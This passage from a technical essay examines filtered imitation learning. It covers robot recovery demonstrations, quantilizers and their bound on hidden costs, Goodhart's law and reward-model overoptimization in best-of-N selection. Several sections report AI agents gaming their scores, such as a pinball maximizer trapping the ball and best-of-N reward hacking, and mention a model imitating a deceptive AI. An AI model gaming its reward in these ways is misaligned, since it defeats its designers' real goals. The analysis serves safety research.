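In the human demonstrations, people did the task with their own hands while a camera recorded their view. Adding 300 of these successful demonstrations did not improve recovery, whereas adding 50 robot recoveries raised the recovery rate from zero to 52.5%. The recoveries also improved performance from the normal start, probably in part because the robot makes mistakes there too. The table has no row for 100 successful robot demonstrations, so some of that improvement may come from having more robot data.

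People recorded about 517 recoveries per hour with their own hands, compared with 49 per hour by steering the robot. But a hand moves differently from a gripper, so EgoRecovery uses the human recordings only to learn when a correction is needed and how large it should be, and learns the direction and grip from the robot's own recordings. With 50 successful robot demonstrations and 300 human recoveries but no robot recoveries, the robot recovered only 8.8% of the time.

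The staged failures in the test came from the same families as those in the training data, which favors policies trained on recoveries. Ge and colleagues limit their claims to such related failures. Hu and colleagues doubt that staged failures resemble the mistakes a policy would make by itself, so RaC waits for the robot to make a mistake. Neither study tested the other's method.

Simulation is another source of recoveries. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, start from one demonstration, generate many variations and keep those that still succeed. They score trajectories that strayed a moderate distance from the original above near-copies, whereas a filter for excellence would do the reverse. On a task of rotating a box with two arms, clones trained on this data succeeded 82% of the time on a real robot, against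 35% for clones trained on variations that only moved the starting positions.

### Keeping the good parts of bad demonstrations

Designers can also keep the recoveries already in their recordings by filtering shorter segments, if they score them suitably. Ranking segments by speed would still discard the driver who turned back, but scoring them by advantage can give the recovery a high score. If drivers who have missed the exit need another 15 minutes on average, and one who turns round at the next junction needs 13, turning round has an advantage of two minutes, even though the whole drive is slow. Both advantage weighting and the quantile filter on actions would favor it. However, few drivers miss the exit, so the average is estimated from little data.

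*Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025) proposes a filter for demonstrations by untrained people. The filter first looks for demonstrations that are inconsistent with the rest, then divides the task into stages and measures how far each stage of a demonstration is from the typical version. It removes only the most distant stages. But recoveries are also unusual, so such a filter could remove them along with the mistakes.

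*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (Zhang, preprint, October 2026) uses an AI agent to control the robot and demonstrate recoveries from the policy's own failures. If the policy cannot continue from where the agent stopped, the agent extends the demonstration. An automatic grader then scores each of the agent's actions in the situation where it occurred, and only unbroken stretches above a threshold enter the training data. The data can therefore include a retreat after a clumsy approach without including the approach itself.

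Zhang fine-tuned π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, in simulation on data that included recoveries, and compared it with the same model trained for equally long on its original data. The model trained with recoveries succeeded in 88 of 100 scenes, and the other in 78. In an earlier experiment, a small clone trained with 26 recovery segments succeeded in 112 of 130 attempts, up from 102. Chance could explain either gap, and Zhang calls the results preliminary.

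Labels such as RECAP's make it possible to keep the mistakes too, because a robot can learn from a failure labeled bad without being trained to imitate it.

### Mistakes in language-model training text

A language model's errors can compound too, because each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next. In simplified text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that text length made little difference to how well the model imitated its source, though they describe these results as more nuanced than those for games and robots. Hu and colleagues liken RaC's retries to language models' backtracking while reasoning, but did not test the comparison.

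Most published text shows only the finished work. A textbook solution rarely includes a wrong step followed by its correction, and a filter that favors textbook prose makes such passages rarer still. In *How to Learn From Mistakes on Grade-School Math Problems*, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested the value of these passages by pretraining small models on artificial arithmetic problems. They inserted wrong steps into some of the training solutions, each followed immediately by a correction. The models trained on these solutions solved more problems than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. The researchers could mark every error exactly in these artificial problems, which would be much harder with web text.

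A model does not need to learn to recover from toxicity, so any benefit of training on toxic text has to come from its contrast with ordinary text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models of about one billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary and toxic web text. The models that had seen more toxic text produced more of it at first. But they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their internal activity, which made it easier to suppress by adjusting that activity while the model was writing. After this adjustment, they had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than models trained only on the cleaner text.

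The result depends on the second step, since a developer who included the toxic text but skipped the treatment would have a worse model. The quality tokens that Korbak and colleagues tested have a similar weakness, since they help only if whoever runs the model supplies the good one. Filtering leaves the model with less information about what to avoid, but it needs no later step.

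## Filtered imitation as a quantilizer and the guarantee it gives

Selection with a plain filter can do only a provably limited amount of harm, even counting kinds of harm that nobody thought to score. The proof comes from research on quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution, ranked by score.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to the maximizer, which takes whichever action scores highest, however strange it is. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. An agent that accepts any action with a high enough score might still build a maximizer to do its task. A quantilizer would rarely do this if hardly any of the people in its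 base distribution would.

Let D(x) be the probability of behavior x in the base distribution, U(x) its score, and M_q the threshold that the top fraction q reaches. The quantilizer's distribution is

$$Q_q(x) = \frac{D(x)}{q}\ \text{ if } U(x) > M_q, \qquad Q_q(x) = 0\ \text{ if } U(x) < M_q$$

Behaviors that score exactly M_q get the remaining probability. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution perfectly, and as q approaches zero, it always picks the best behavior that appears in that distribution.

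A company that trains a model to imitate only the fastest 100 of its 1,000 recorded drives has built an approximate quantilizer with q = 0.1. The filter raises each kept drive's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100, a factor of 1/q = 10. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, nevertheless describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. According to Carey, researchers working on planning independently rediscovered the method in 2017.

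### The bound on hidden cost

Let c(x) be any cost that the score leaves out, such as the harm done by running a red light. It can be zero but not negative. No behavior becomes more than 1/q times as likely under the filter, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[c] = \sum_x Q_q(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x \frac{D(x)}{q}\,c(x) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The average hidden cost c under filtered imitation is at most 1/q times its average among the demonstrators. The proof doesn't depend on which hidden cost c is, so the bound holds for every hidden cost at once.

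Ten of the company's 1,000 drives ran a red light. If all ten are among the fastest 100, they make up 10% of the kept drives, which is the worst case at q = 0.1. At q = 0.01 the company keeps ten drives, all of which could have run a red light, so the bound guarantees nothing.

In the table, driving times again follow a bell curve with an average of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of three minutes. The last column assumes that the company would count each red light as a loss of 100 minutes if it thought to score them.

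| Selection fraction q | Drives kept | Most that can have run a light | Average time of kept drives | Worst-case average including red lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 30.0 min | 31.0 min |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2% | 27.6 min | 29.6 min |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10% | 24.7 min | 34.7 min |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100% | 22.0 min | 122.0 min |

A mild filter, at about q = 0.45, gives the best guarantee here. Tighter filters make the drives even faster, but the possible hidden harm increases by more than the benefit from speed.

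The likely outcome may be far from the worst case. If running a light saves one minute, drives that ran a light would make up on average about 1.7% of the fastest tenth and 2.3% of the fastest hundredth. The hidden cost comes close to the bound only when it is closely tied to the score, for example if running the light were the main way to drive fast.

### Why no other strategy does better at the same ratio

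The maximum ratio is the largest factor by which selection makes any behavior more likely than it was in the base distribution. For a quantilizer, it is at most 1/q. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same maximum ratio has a higher average score. To see why, suppose no behavior x may receive more than 1/q times its base probability D(x). The average score is highest when the highest-scoring behavior gets its full allowance, then the next, until the probabilities sum to one. They do so exactly when the top fraction q of the base distribution has received its allowance, which gives the quantilizer.

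A strategy that makes some behavior more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution loses the guarantee, because all the hidden harm could come from that behavior, and the average harm would then rise by more than a factor of 1/q. If the strategy picks something no demonstrator ever did, the possible harm has no limit. Carey points out that many published methods that mix imitation and optimization therefore lack the guarantee. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any single angle has probability zero in the base distribution, so an algorithm that always picks the angle with the best blend of score and resemblance to humans has no guarantee, however much weight it gives to resemblance.

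At the red-light junction with β = 1, advantage weighting made the forecourt 8.4 times as likely as it was among the drivers and saved 1.55 minutes on average. A quantilizer with the same maximum ratio also takes the forecourt 42% of the time, but it takes the slip road the rest of the time and never waits, which saves 1.84 minutes on average. However, its KL divergence from the drivers is 1.38, about twice the weighted policy's 0.68. The quantilizer saves the most time possible for a given maximum ratio, while advantage weighting saves the most for a given KL divergence.

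The maximum ratio is a better measure against rare disasters, because a small KL divergence can accompany a very large ratio. Suppose one driver in a million does something catastrophic and a new policy does it one time in a hundred. The policy does it 10,000 times as often, but its KL divergence from the drivers is only about 0.08. A policy that changes the drivers' 70–30 split between two lanes to 90–10 has a larger KL divergence (0.116).

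### Whole drives or single segments

The bound applies to whatever unit the filter selects. If the company keeps the fastest tenth of drives, no drive becomes more than ten times as likely. If it keeps the fastest tenth of actions in each of the 20 segments, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' quantile filter would, each action can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of 20 actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely.

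Suppose that in each segment one driver in ten speeds, independently of what happened before, and speeding is the fastest action. A clone of the actions that survive a segment-by-segment filter speeds in all 20 segments, while the drivers speed in two on average. If speeding does a fixed amount of harm in each segment, the total harm is ten times as high, and the guarantee holds. But if the brakes fail only when a van speeds all the way, the chance of failure rises from one in 10²⁰ to certainty, even though every action in the drive is ordinary. MIRI notes that Taylor's paper identifies repeated decisions as a situation where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

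A segment-by-segment filter can still limit the ratio for whole drives to ten, but it would have to keep the best 89% of actions in each segment, since 0.89²⁰ is about 0.1. If half of all actions are good, this raises the average number of good segments from 10 to about 11. Filtering whole drives at q = 0.1 has the same maximum ratio and gives about 14. In the earlier comparison, the segment-by-segment filter reached 20 good segments only because it made a one-in-a-million drive certain.

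### Maximum ratios for weights and labels

Exponential advantage weights put no general limit on the ratio. If only one action in a thousand is better than average, lowering the temperature β far enough makes the policy choose it every time, a ratio of 1,000. The cap of 20 that Peng and colleagues put on the weights doesn't prevent this, because the other actions' weights can still shrink toward zero, so limiting the ratio also requires a floor on the weights.

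Larchenko's garment-folding system clips advantages to between −2 and 2, so no action can become more than e⁴, or about 55, times as likely. An action can get close to that limit only if nearly all the other actions have a clipped advantage of −2. If the clipped advantages in a situation average zero, the average weight is at least one. The largest weight is e², so no action can then become more than about 7.4 times as likely.

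The table compares the limits. The last column gives the largest possible ratio for a whole sequence of 20 choices.

| Method | Limit for one choice | Limit for 20 choices in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the top tenth of whole trajectories | 10 | 10 |
| Keep the top tenth of actions in each situation | 10 | 10²⁰ |
| Ask for the "good" label, earned by 30% of actions in each situation | 3.3 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
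| Advantage weights, clipped to between −2 and 2 | 55 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| Advantage weights, no clipping | None | None |

The large numbers are upper limits, and a real policy would rarely come near them. But beyond a few choices, the 1/q argument gives no useful guarantee for a policy that selects action by action, as most robot systems that use weights or labels do.

Prompting a language model is also a form of selection. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) argues that a model like GPT-3 acts as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. If a prompt begins one document in a million, a model trained to copy human text responds as if it were drawing from that millionth of its base distribution. Harmful text that is equally rare in the base distribution could then make up all of its output.

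### When hidden benefits cancel hidden costs

The proof requires costs that are never negative. Carey's 2019 paper studies what happens when the score can also leave out benefits. It builds on the condition described earlier, that the hidden part of the reward, I, averages no worse than −k among the demonstrators. Carey calls such demonstrations k-adequate. If no behavior has a hidden benefit larger than c, the quantilizer's average true performance satisfies

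$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With no hidden benefits, c is zero and the limit on hidden loss is k/q, as before. Suppose instead that running a red light does harm equivalent to 1,000 minutes, while 5% of drivers stop to help at an accident, which is worth 200 minutes. Harm and benefit each average 10 minutes per drive, so the drivers' hidden reward averages zero and k = 0. The fastest tenth could include all ten drivers who ran a light and none of those who stopped to help, which makes the hidden loss 100 minutes per drive. Running a red light is still only ten times as common as before, but the filter has also removed the good behavior that made up for it.

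The formula allows for this, but with c = 200 and q = 0.1 its bound on the loss is 1,800 minutes, which is too loose to be useful. Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about what the score omits.

| What the score may omit | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of any size, limited benefits | Quantilizer | The formula above |
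| Benefits of any size, losses up to c | Maximizer or imitator, whichever is higher | Best score minus c, or demonstrators' average score minus k |
| Losses and benefits of any size | Exact imitator | Demonstrators' average score minus k |

When losses are limited, an intermediate strategy can't guarantee more than a weighted average of what the maximizer and the imitator guarantee, so one of those two is always at least as good. If the worst hidden loss on any drive were a two-minute delay, the company might as well take the fastest drive. When neither losses nor benefits are limited, any departure from the demonstrators makes some action more common and another less common. The more common action could have a large hidden loss and the less common one a large hidden benefit, as with the drivers who ran lights and the drivers who helped, so the result could be arbitrarily bad.

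The quantilizer's guarantee is therefore most useful in tasks where the score captures nearly everything good about a behavior but may miss something bad, as is probably true of parcel delivery. It is less useful for running a company or advising a government, because a score misses much of what a good person does in those roles.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a score that differed from the real goal. The demonstrators were people playing the games.

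| Task | Human trajectories | What the score rewards | What the designer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Being far to the right | Reaching the finish line quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward at the ankle | Hopping far without falling |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points | Points without trapping the ball between bumpers |

(The paper's figures for Hopper's two demonstrators, 1,462 and 2,273, add up to 3,735.)

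For each task, Carey ranked whole trajectories by score, trained a policy to imitate the top fraction q, and compared it with a policy trained to imitate all the trajectories and with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the score. The results cover q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each, although the paper's methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

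The other two maximizers also exploited their scores, like the pinball player that trapped the ball. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, and the hopping robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers always had better true performance than the maximizers. On Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of all the data, but those with larger q barely improved on it. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

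The theory instead predicts that quantilizers should do best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three environments where the hidden reward can never be positive and so the only one where the guarantee applies. Quantilizing probably worked in Hopper, despite the lack of a guarantee, because the score was a good measure of how well humans played. Players who leaned forward more also tended to hop further, so the filter picked better players.

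The amount of data may also matter. The top 1% is 38 trajectories for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and about four for Video Pinball, and a network can learn little from four games. In Hopper, the clone moved each joint by the average of its predicted movements instead of choosing at random among the movements that the players made. If half of the players bent a joint and half straightened it, the robot would have kept it still. A quantilizer picks from what the demonstrators did, but this policy could do something that none of them did, and Carey's theorem gives no guarantee for that. The experiment is good evidence that filtered imitation avoids the crude exploits of a maximizer, but weak evidence that filtering improves on plain imitation.

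### From the kept drives to the clone

The bound applies to the kept drives, but the company deploys a clone trained on them. According to Carey, the clone differs from the kept drives because the recordings are only a sample of the drivers' behavior and the network only approximates the filtered set.

The second error matters most for rare events. If the clone's distribution of drives is within a total variation distance of 0.02 of the kept drives, it runs a red light on at most 12% of drives at q = 0.1, instead of 10%. If a disaster happens on one human drive in a million, the filter can raise the rate to at most one in 100,000, but with an error of 0.02 the clone could cause it on up to about 2% of drives. Filtering also makes the error larger, because it leaves the network with less data and removes most examples of how to recover from a mistake. The bound does not limit the van's next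 action in a situation that no kept drive covers.

The bound can fail by chance even if the network is perfect. Suppose traffic is heavy on 900 of the 1,000 drives. Ten drivers ran a light, nine in heavy traffic and one in light traffic. If the company keeps the fastest 109 drives, it might get all 100 drives in light traffic and the nine in heavy traffic that ran the light. Ten of the 109 kept drives (9%) ran a light, which is the most the bound allows. But every kept drive in heavy traffic ran the light, so the clone learns to run it whenever traffic is heavy. Traffic is still heavy on 90% of drives, so the clone runs the light on about 90% of them.

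As with the drawbridge, the clone can't copy the good luck that put most of the kept drives in light traffic. The 1/q limit carries over to the clone only if luck plays no part in which drives the filter keeps. The company can take luck out of the score by ranking each drive against others in the same traffic, which restores the limit here and improves safety as well as performance. The fastest 11% of the heavy-traffic drives would be 98 drives, and at most nine of them ran a light.

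### Whether the base distribution is safe

A limit of ten times the demonstrators' hidden cost is reassuring only if that cost is very small, and there may be too few recordings to establish this. If none of the company's 1,000 drives ended in a crash, the demonstrators' true crash rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The guarantee would then only keep the imitator's crash rate below 3% at q = 0.1 and below 30% at q = 0.01.

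*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) shows why the choice of base distribution matters. In its model, an agent explores a set of states, some of which report a high reward when the true reward is zero. The agent then picks at random among the states whose reported reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If high rewards are common and at most 0.1% of states give false reports, this agent loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward, while agents that maximize can lose nearly all of it. But choosing at random among high-scoring policies instead of states can fail. If many different routes lead to the one false state, most of the high-scoring policies may be ways of getting there. Similarly, picking at random among the 100 fastest drives offers little protection if nearly all of them were fast because the driver ran the same red light.

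For a general-purpose AI, the natural base distribution is a language model that has learned to imitate people. Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a model prompted to write what a good person would do in some task, and argues that quantilizing adds little to it. One sample from the model is about as safe as a random good person, but no more capable. Taking the best of many samples gives more capable output, but it draws from rarer parts of the distribution, where the model might imitate a brilliant biologist whose invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI pretending to be one. In Jermyn's view, quantilizing makes the model more dangerous to the same extent that it makes it more powerful. It also takes a lot of computation, since finding an output in the top thousandth requires about 1,000 samples.

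In a reply, a commenter accepts much of this but disputes the comparison, arguing that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate at all, in cases where the base distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. The commenter thinks the larger problem is that the base distribution may be unsafe. The commenter also suggests avoiding repeated sampling by training a second model on the filtered outputs, which is filtered behavioral cloning.

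The reply makes the stronger case about what quantilizers are for. In the example of the company's drives, a filter at q = 0.5 lowers the worst-case average from 31.0 to 29.6 minutes, so a mild quantilizer can be useful. Jermyn's objection applies to tasks that hardly any human could do. If one person in a million could solve a problem, a quantilizer needs q near one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows any hidden cost that occurs as rarely as the solution.

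Another comment says that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agrees and doubts that useful limits exist. Strictly, the proof only requires the demonstrators' average cost to be small. But an unlikely catastrophe can dominate that average without appearing in the data, so the objection is serious in practice.

Another commenter proposes feeding a model's best outputs back into its training data, so that the performance it treats as ordinary gradually improves. Each round then takes its base distribution from the previous round. If every round keeps the top 5%, the maximum ratio relative to the original humans can reach 20 after one round, 400 after two and 8,000 after three, though each step looks mild. The commenter does not claim to know whether this would be safer. Jermyn replies that gradual improvement might avoid a sudden switch to imitating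 something inhuman, but does not find this very comforting, because a continuous path might lead from an average person to a dangerous system.

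## How strong selection becomes optimization of the score

A filter that keeps half of the company's drives barely changes the clone, but one that kept a single drive in a million would amount to a search for the fastest possible drive. There is no sharp line between the two, though designers can measure how strongly a filter selects and weigh the benefit against the risk each time they make it stricter.

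### Bits of selection

Halving a set of possibilities applies one bit of selection, so keeping the top fraction q applies

$$\log_2\frac{1}{q}\ \text{bits}$$

This is also the KL divergence, in bits, of the kept drives from all the drives, because filtering makes each kept drive exactly 1/q times as likely.

If scores follow a bell curve and we keep the top fraction q, the average kept example scores φ(z)/q standard deviations above the mean, where z is the threshold in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The true quality of the kept examples rises by less. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, an example that scores one standard deviation higher is on average half a standard deviation better in quality.

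| Selection fraction q | Bits | Average score | Average true quality | Largest possible rise in a hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1,000 times |

The first tenfold tightening of selection raises quality by 0.88, the second by 0.46 and the third by 0.35, while the 1/q bound on hidden harm grows tenfold each time. The gains keep shrinking because doubling the total gain takes roughly four times as many bits of selection.

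A designer can use these two columns to choose q. Suppose rare disasters, which the correlation does not capture, lower the demonstrators' average quality by 0.01 standard deviations. In the worst case, filtering raises this loss to 0.01/q. The gain minus the worst-case loss is largest at q ≈ 0.05, where it is 1.03 − 0.20 = 0.83. At q = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 1.00 and the gain is 1.33, and at q = 0.001 the loss is six times the gain. If the demonstrators' average loss is a tenth as large, the best q falls to about 0.006, and if it is ten times as large, the best q rises to about 0.3. How far a designer can safely tighten the filter therefore depends mostly on the size of these hidden losses, which is hard to learn from a limited number of recordings.

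### Four ways a score stops tracking quality

The table assumes that score and quality stay related in the same way no matter how high the score is. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less useful once people select for it or aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four categories.

In regressional Goodhart, the score is quality plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. The company's fastest drives had good drivers but also short waits at the lights. Quality still rises, but by less than the score, as in the table. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

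In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks quality in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Suppose that faster drivers are generally more skilled, but nobody can legally finish the route in under 22 minutes. If driving times average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of three, about four of the 1,000 drives are under 22 minutes and therefore illegal. These make up 4% of the fastest tenth and all of the fastest four drives.

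Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises a score without affecting what made it a good sign of quality. Suppose the company scores drives by how seldom the driver brakes, because drivers who look far ahead brake less and have fewer accidents. A clone of the top drives may learn to brake less without learning to look ahead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a learned score comes to favor length, and selecting on it produces longer answers that are no better.

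Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other people manipulate the score for their own aims. If the company pays a bonus for every drive that enters the training set, some drivers will switch off the recorder before the last delivery. On the web, the author of a harmful page can write it to score well. If one page in a million is of this kind and all of them pass a filter at q = 0.001, they make up one in a thousand of the pages kept.

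### Heavy-tailed errors

Regressional Goodhart can slow the gain from selection or cancel it, depending on how often the score has very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error. They keep only examples whose score exceeds a threshold t and let t grow.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If X is heavy-tailed and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then

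$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X+V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

When errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, the most likely way for an example to reach an extreme score is a single enormous error, which gives no information about the example's quality. As the filter tightens, the average quality of the kept examples therefore falls back to the average of all examples. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the kept examples grows without limit.

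A faulty clock has a similar effect. Suppose one of the company's 1,000 drives, by an average driver, is recorded as taking five minutes because the clock failed. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, the fastest 100 drives average 0.87 standard deviations above the mean in quality, slightly less than without the fault. The fastest ten average about 1.2, and the fastest one is the faulty recording, whose expected quality is just the mean.

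*Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to cases where quality has an upper limit, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose half of all drives are good, being good adds one point to a drive's score, and the rest of the score is random error. The table shows the chance that a drive with a given high score is good, for three kinds of error.

| Score | Normal error | Error with an exponential tail | Error with a power-law tail |
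|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 71% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

If the error is normal with a standard deviation of one, tighter selection keeps raising quality. If its tail is exponential, shrinking by a factor of e per point, quality reaches a plateau. If it has a power-law tail that falls with the fourth power of the error, quality returns to the 50% of a randomly chosen drive. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) adds that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores, so each further tightening lowers quality.

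Gui and colleagues also simulated 162 combinations of error type, quality distribution and correlation. When errors were strongly heavy-tailed, quality peaked and then fell as selection became stronger, at every correlation they tried in their main setting. A higher correlation reduced the decline and shifted it to stronger selection, so a better score does not necessarily prevent the decline.

### When bad examples vary more than good ones

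Even normally distributed errors can make strong selection harmful if they depend on quality. Suppose 90% of drivers are careful and average 29 minutes, with a standard deviation of two minutes. The other 10% are reckless and average 31 minutes, because they often have to stop and deal with trouble they cause, but their standard deviation is four minutes.

| Drives kept | Selection fraction q | Share of reckless drivers |
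|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 10% |
| Under 29 minutes | 0.48 | 6% |
| Under 27 minutes | 0.16 | 10% |
| Under 25 minutes | 0.027 | 25% |
| Under 22 minutes | 0.0014 | 85% |

The mild filter removes reckless drivers because they are slower on average, but the strict filters select them. Their times vary more, so nearly all the extremely fast times are theirs. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if errors are normally distributed and vary most at some low level of quality, the quality of what is selected approaches that level as selection gets stronger, which is below what random choice would give.

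Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which selection fails even though the error is zero on average at every level of quality and never heavy-tailed. The errors are large for middling examples and absent for the rest, so the extreme scores all belong to middling examples. Checking that a score is right on average is therefore not enough.

Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, a public reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by another language model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality, and they point to earlier experiments in which optimizing a reward model made answers worse.

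### Experiments that vary the strength

Most recent experiments on strong selection use best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as before, so best-of-N resembles a filter with q = 1/N. Researchers can vary N without retraining anything.

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, write 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and compared accuracy at different values of N. With Skywork, a reward model that saw both questions and answers, accuracy kept improving up to N = 256. With another, Tulu, it peaked at N = 64, but the later decline was within the margin of error. When Tulu saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points by N = 256. Hiding the question does not fully explain the fall, because replacing it with a placeholder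 caused no clear decline. The different input format may have made the reward model's scores less reliable.

They also tested 13 reward models on five public sets of problems with 32 answers each. In six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth by score were correct less often than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and then fell by six points by N = 32. With three others, including Starling, any selection did harm, and accuracy at N = 32 was 8 to 17 points below that of a random answer. Strong selection was harmless in most of these tests, but where selection did harm, the harm could start even when selection was very weak.

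*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that quality rose and then fell as N grew. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots chose among candidate actions using scores for safety and task progress. As N grew, they increasingly chose actions whose predicted scores were too high.

Peaks also appear when developers filter training text, as with the mathematics collection, where accuracy dipped at the smallest fractions. But in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the best fraction grew with training compute, probably more because larger models can learn from varied text than because the score failed. So a peak alone does not show that Goodhart's law is at work.

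### Choosing where to stop

Gui and colleagues use a curve Q(u), the average true quality of examples at rank u, where u = 0 is the lowest score and u = 1 the highest. For best-of-N, the average quality is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Selection depends only on how the scores rank, so rescaling them changes nothing. V can fall as N grows only if Q turns downward somewhere. If Q has a single peak, designers can stop at the first N where adding another sample doesn't raise V. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and finds it by solving numerically for the N at which the slope of average true quality is zero.

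The same reasoning applies to filters, where average quality is the unweighted average of Q over the top fraction q. Tightening the filter raises this average as long as the examples just above the threshold are worse than the average kept example. The company could have people review 50 drives just above the threshold and 50 from the rest of the kept set, and tighten only if the first group is clearly worse.

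Reviewing the kept drives also makes some hidden harms easier to find. If one drive in 10,000 is dangerous and all such drives pass a filter at q = 0.001, they make up a tenth of the kept set. A random sample of 50 kept drives would then almost certainly include a dangerous one, while a sample of 50 from the full set would almost certainly include none.

Gui and colleagues tested a similar procedure on the 65 combinations. They used correct answers from half of the problems to check the top eighth of answers by score, and lowered N if that top eighth was worse than average. On the other half of the problems, this beat always using N = 32 by nine points in the six bad combinations and by less than one point overall. How often the reward model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one is a simpler statistic, and it predicted the bad combinations about as well. The spread of the top scores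 predicted them poorly, so designers need some measure of true quality, not just scores, to choose a stopping point.

Good results under mild selection are weak evidence that stronger selection will work. Best-of-N depends mostly on the top 1/N of examples, so a defect confined to the top 0.1%, like the faulty clock, has little effect until N approaches 1,000. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of examples tested.

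Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a worst-case guide. They measure quality by win rate, the chance that a returned answer beats a random answer from the base model. Their method draws N answers and returns one picked at random from the top N/M, so M plays the role of 1/q. Compared with any better policy, its win rate falls short by at most about

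$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\,\epsilon + \frac{1}{N}$$

Here ε is the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the score ranks wrongly. The term 𝓔_M measures how far the better policy exceeds M times the base model's probabilities, so it shrinks as selection tightens. The term Mε accounts for exploitation of the score's errors and grows as selection tightens. With ε = 0.02, Mε is 0.2 at q = 0.1 and reaches 1 at q = 0.02, where the bound guarantees nothing because win rates cannot exceed 1. The bound suggests keeping q well above the score's error rate. This is often too cautious, since Skywork misranked about a fifth of the pairs in Gui and colleagues' test, yet selecting with it still improved accuracy up to N = 256. But Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of choosing among samples can guarantee a substantially better trade-off in the worst case.

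A practical advantage of their method over ordinary best-of-N is that drawing more answers doesn't strengthen the selection, because M stays fixed. With M = 10, a developer who draws 1,000 answers returns one of the best 100 at random.

Some designers change the score or how they choose from it, instead of changing the stopping point. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that a small network, trained on typical answers, identifies as unfamiliar. It reports that quality then kept improving as N grew. For demonstrations, such a penalty would also lower the scores of rare but useful recoveries. Soft best-of-N favors high scores without always taking the top one. In the robot experiments it helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both safety and task completion under every type of error.

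### Stacked filters

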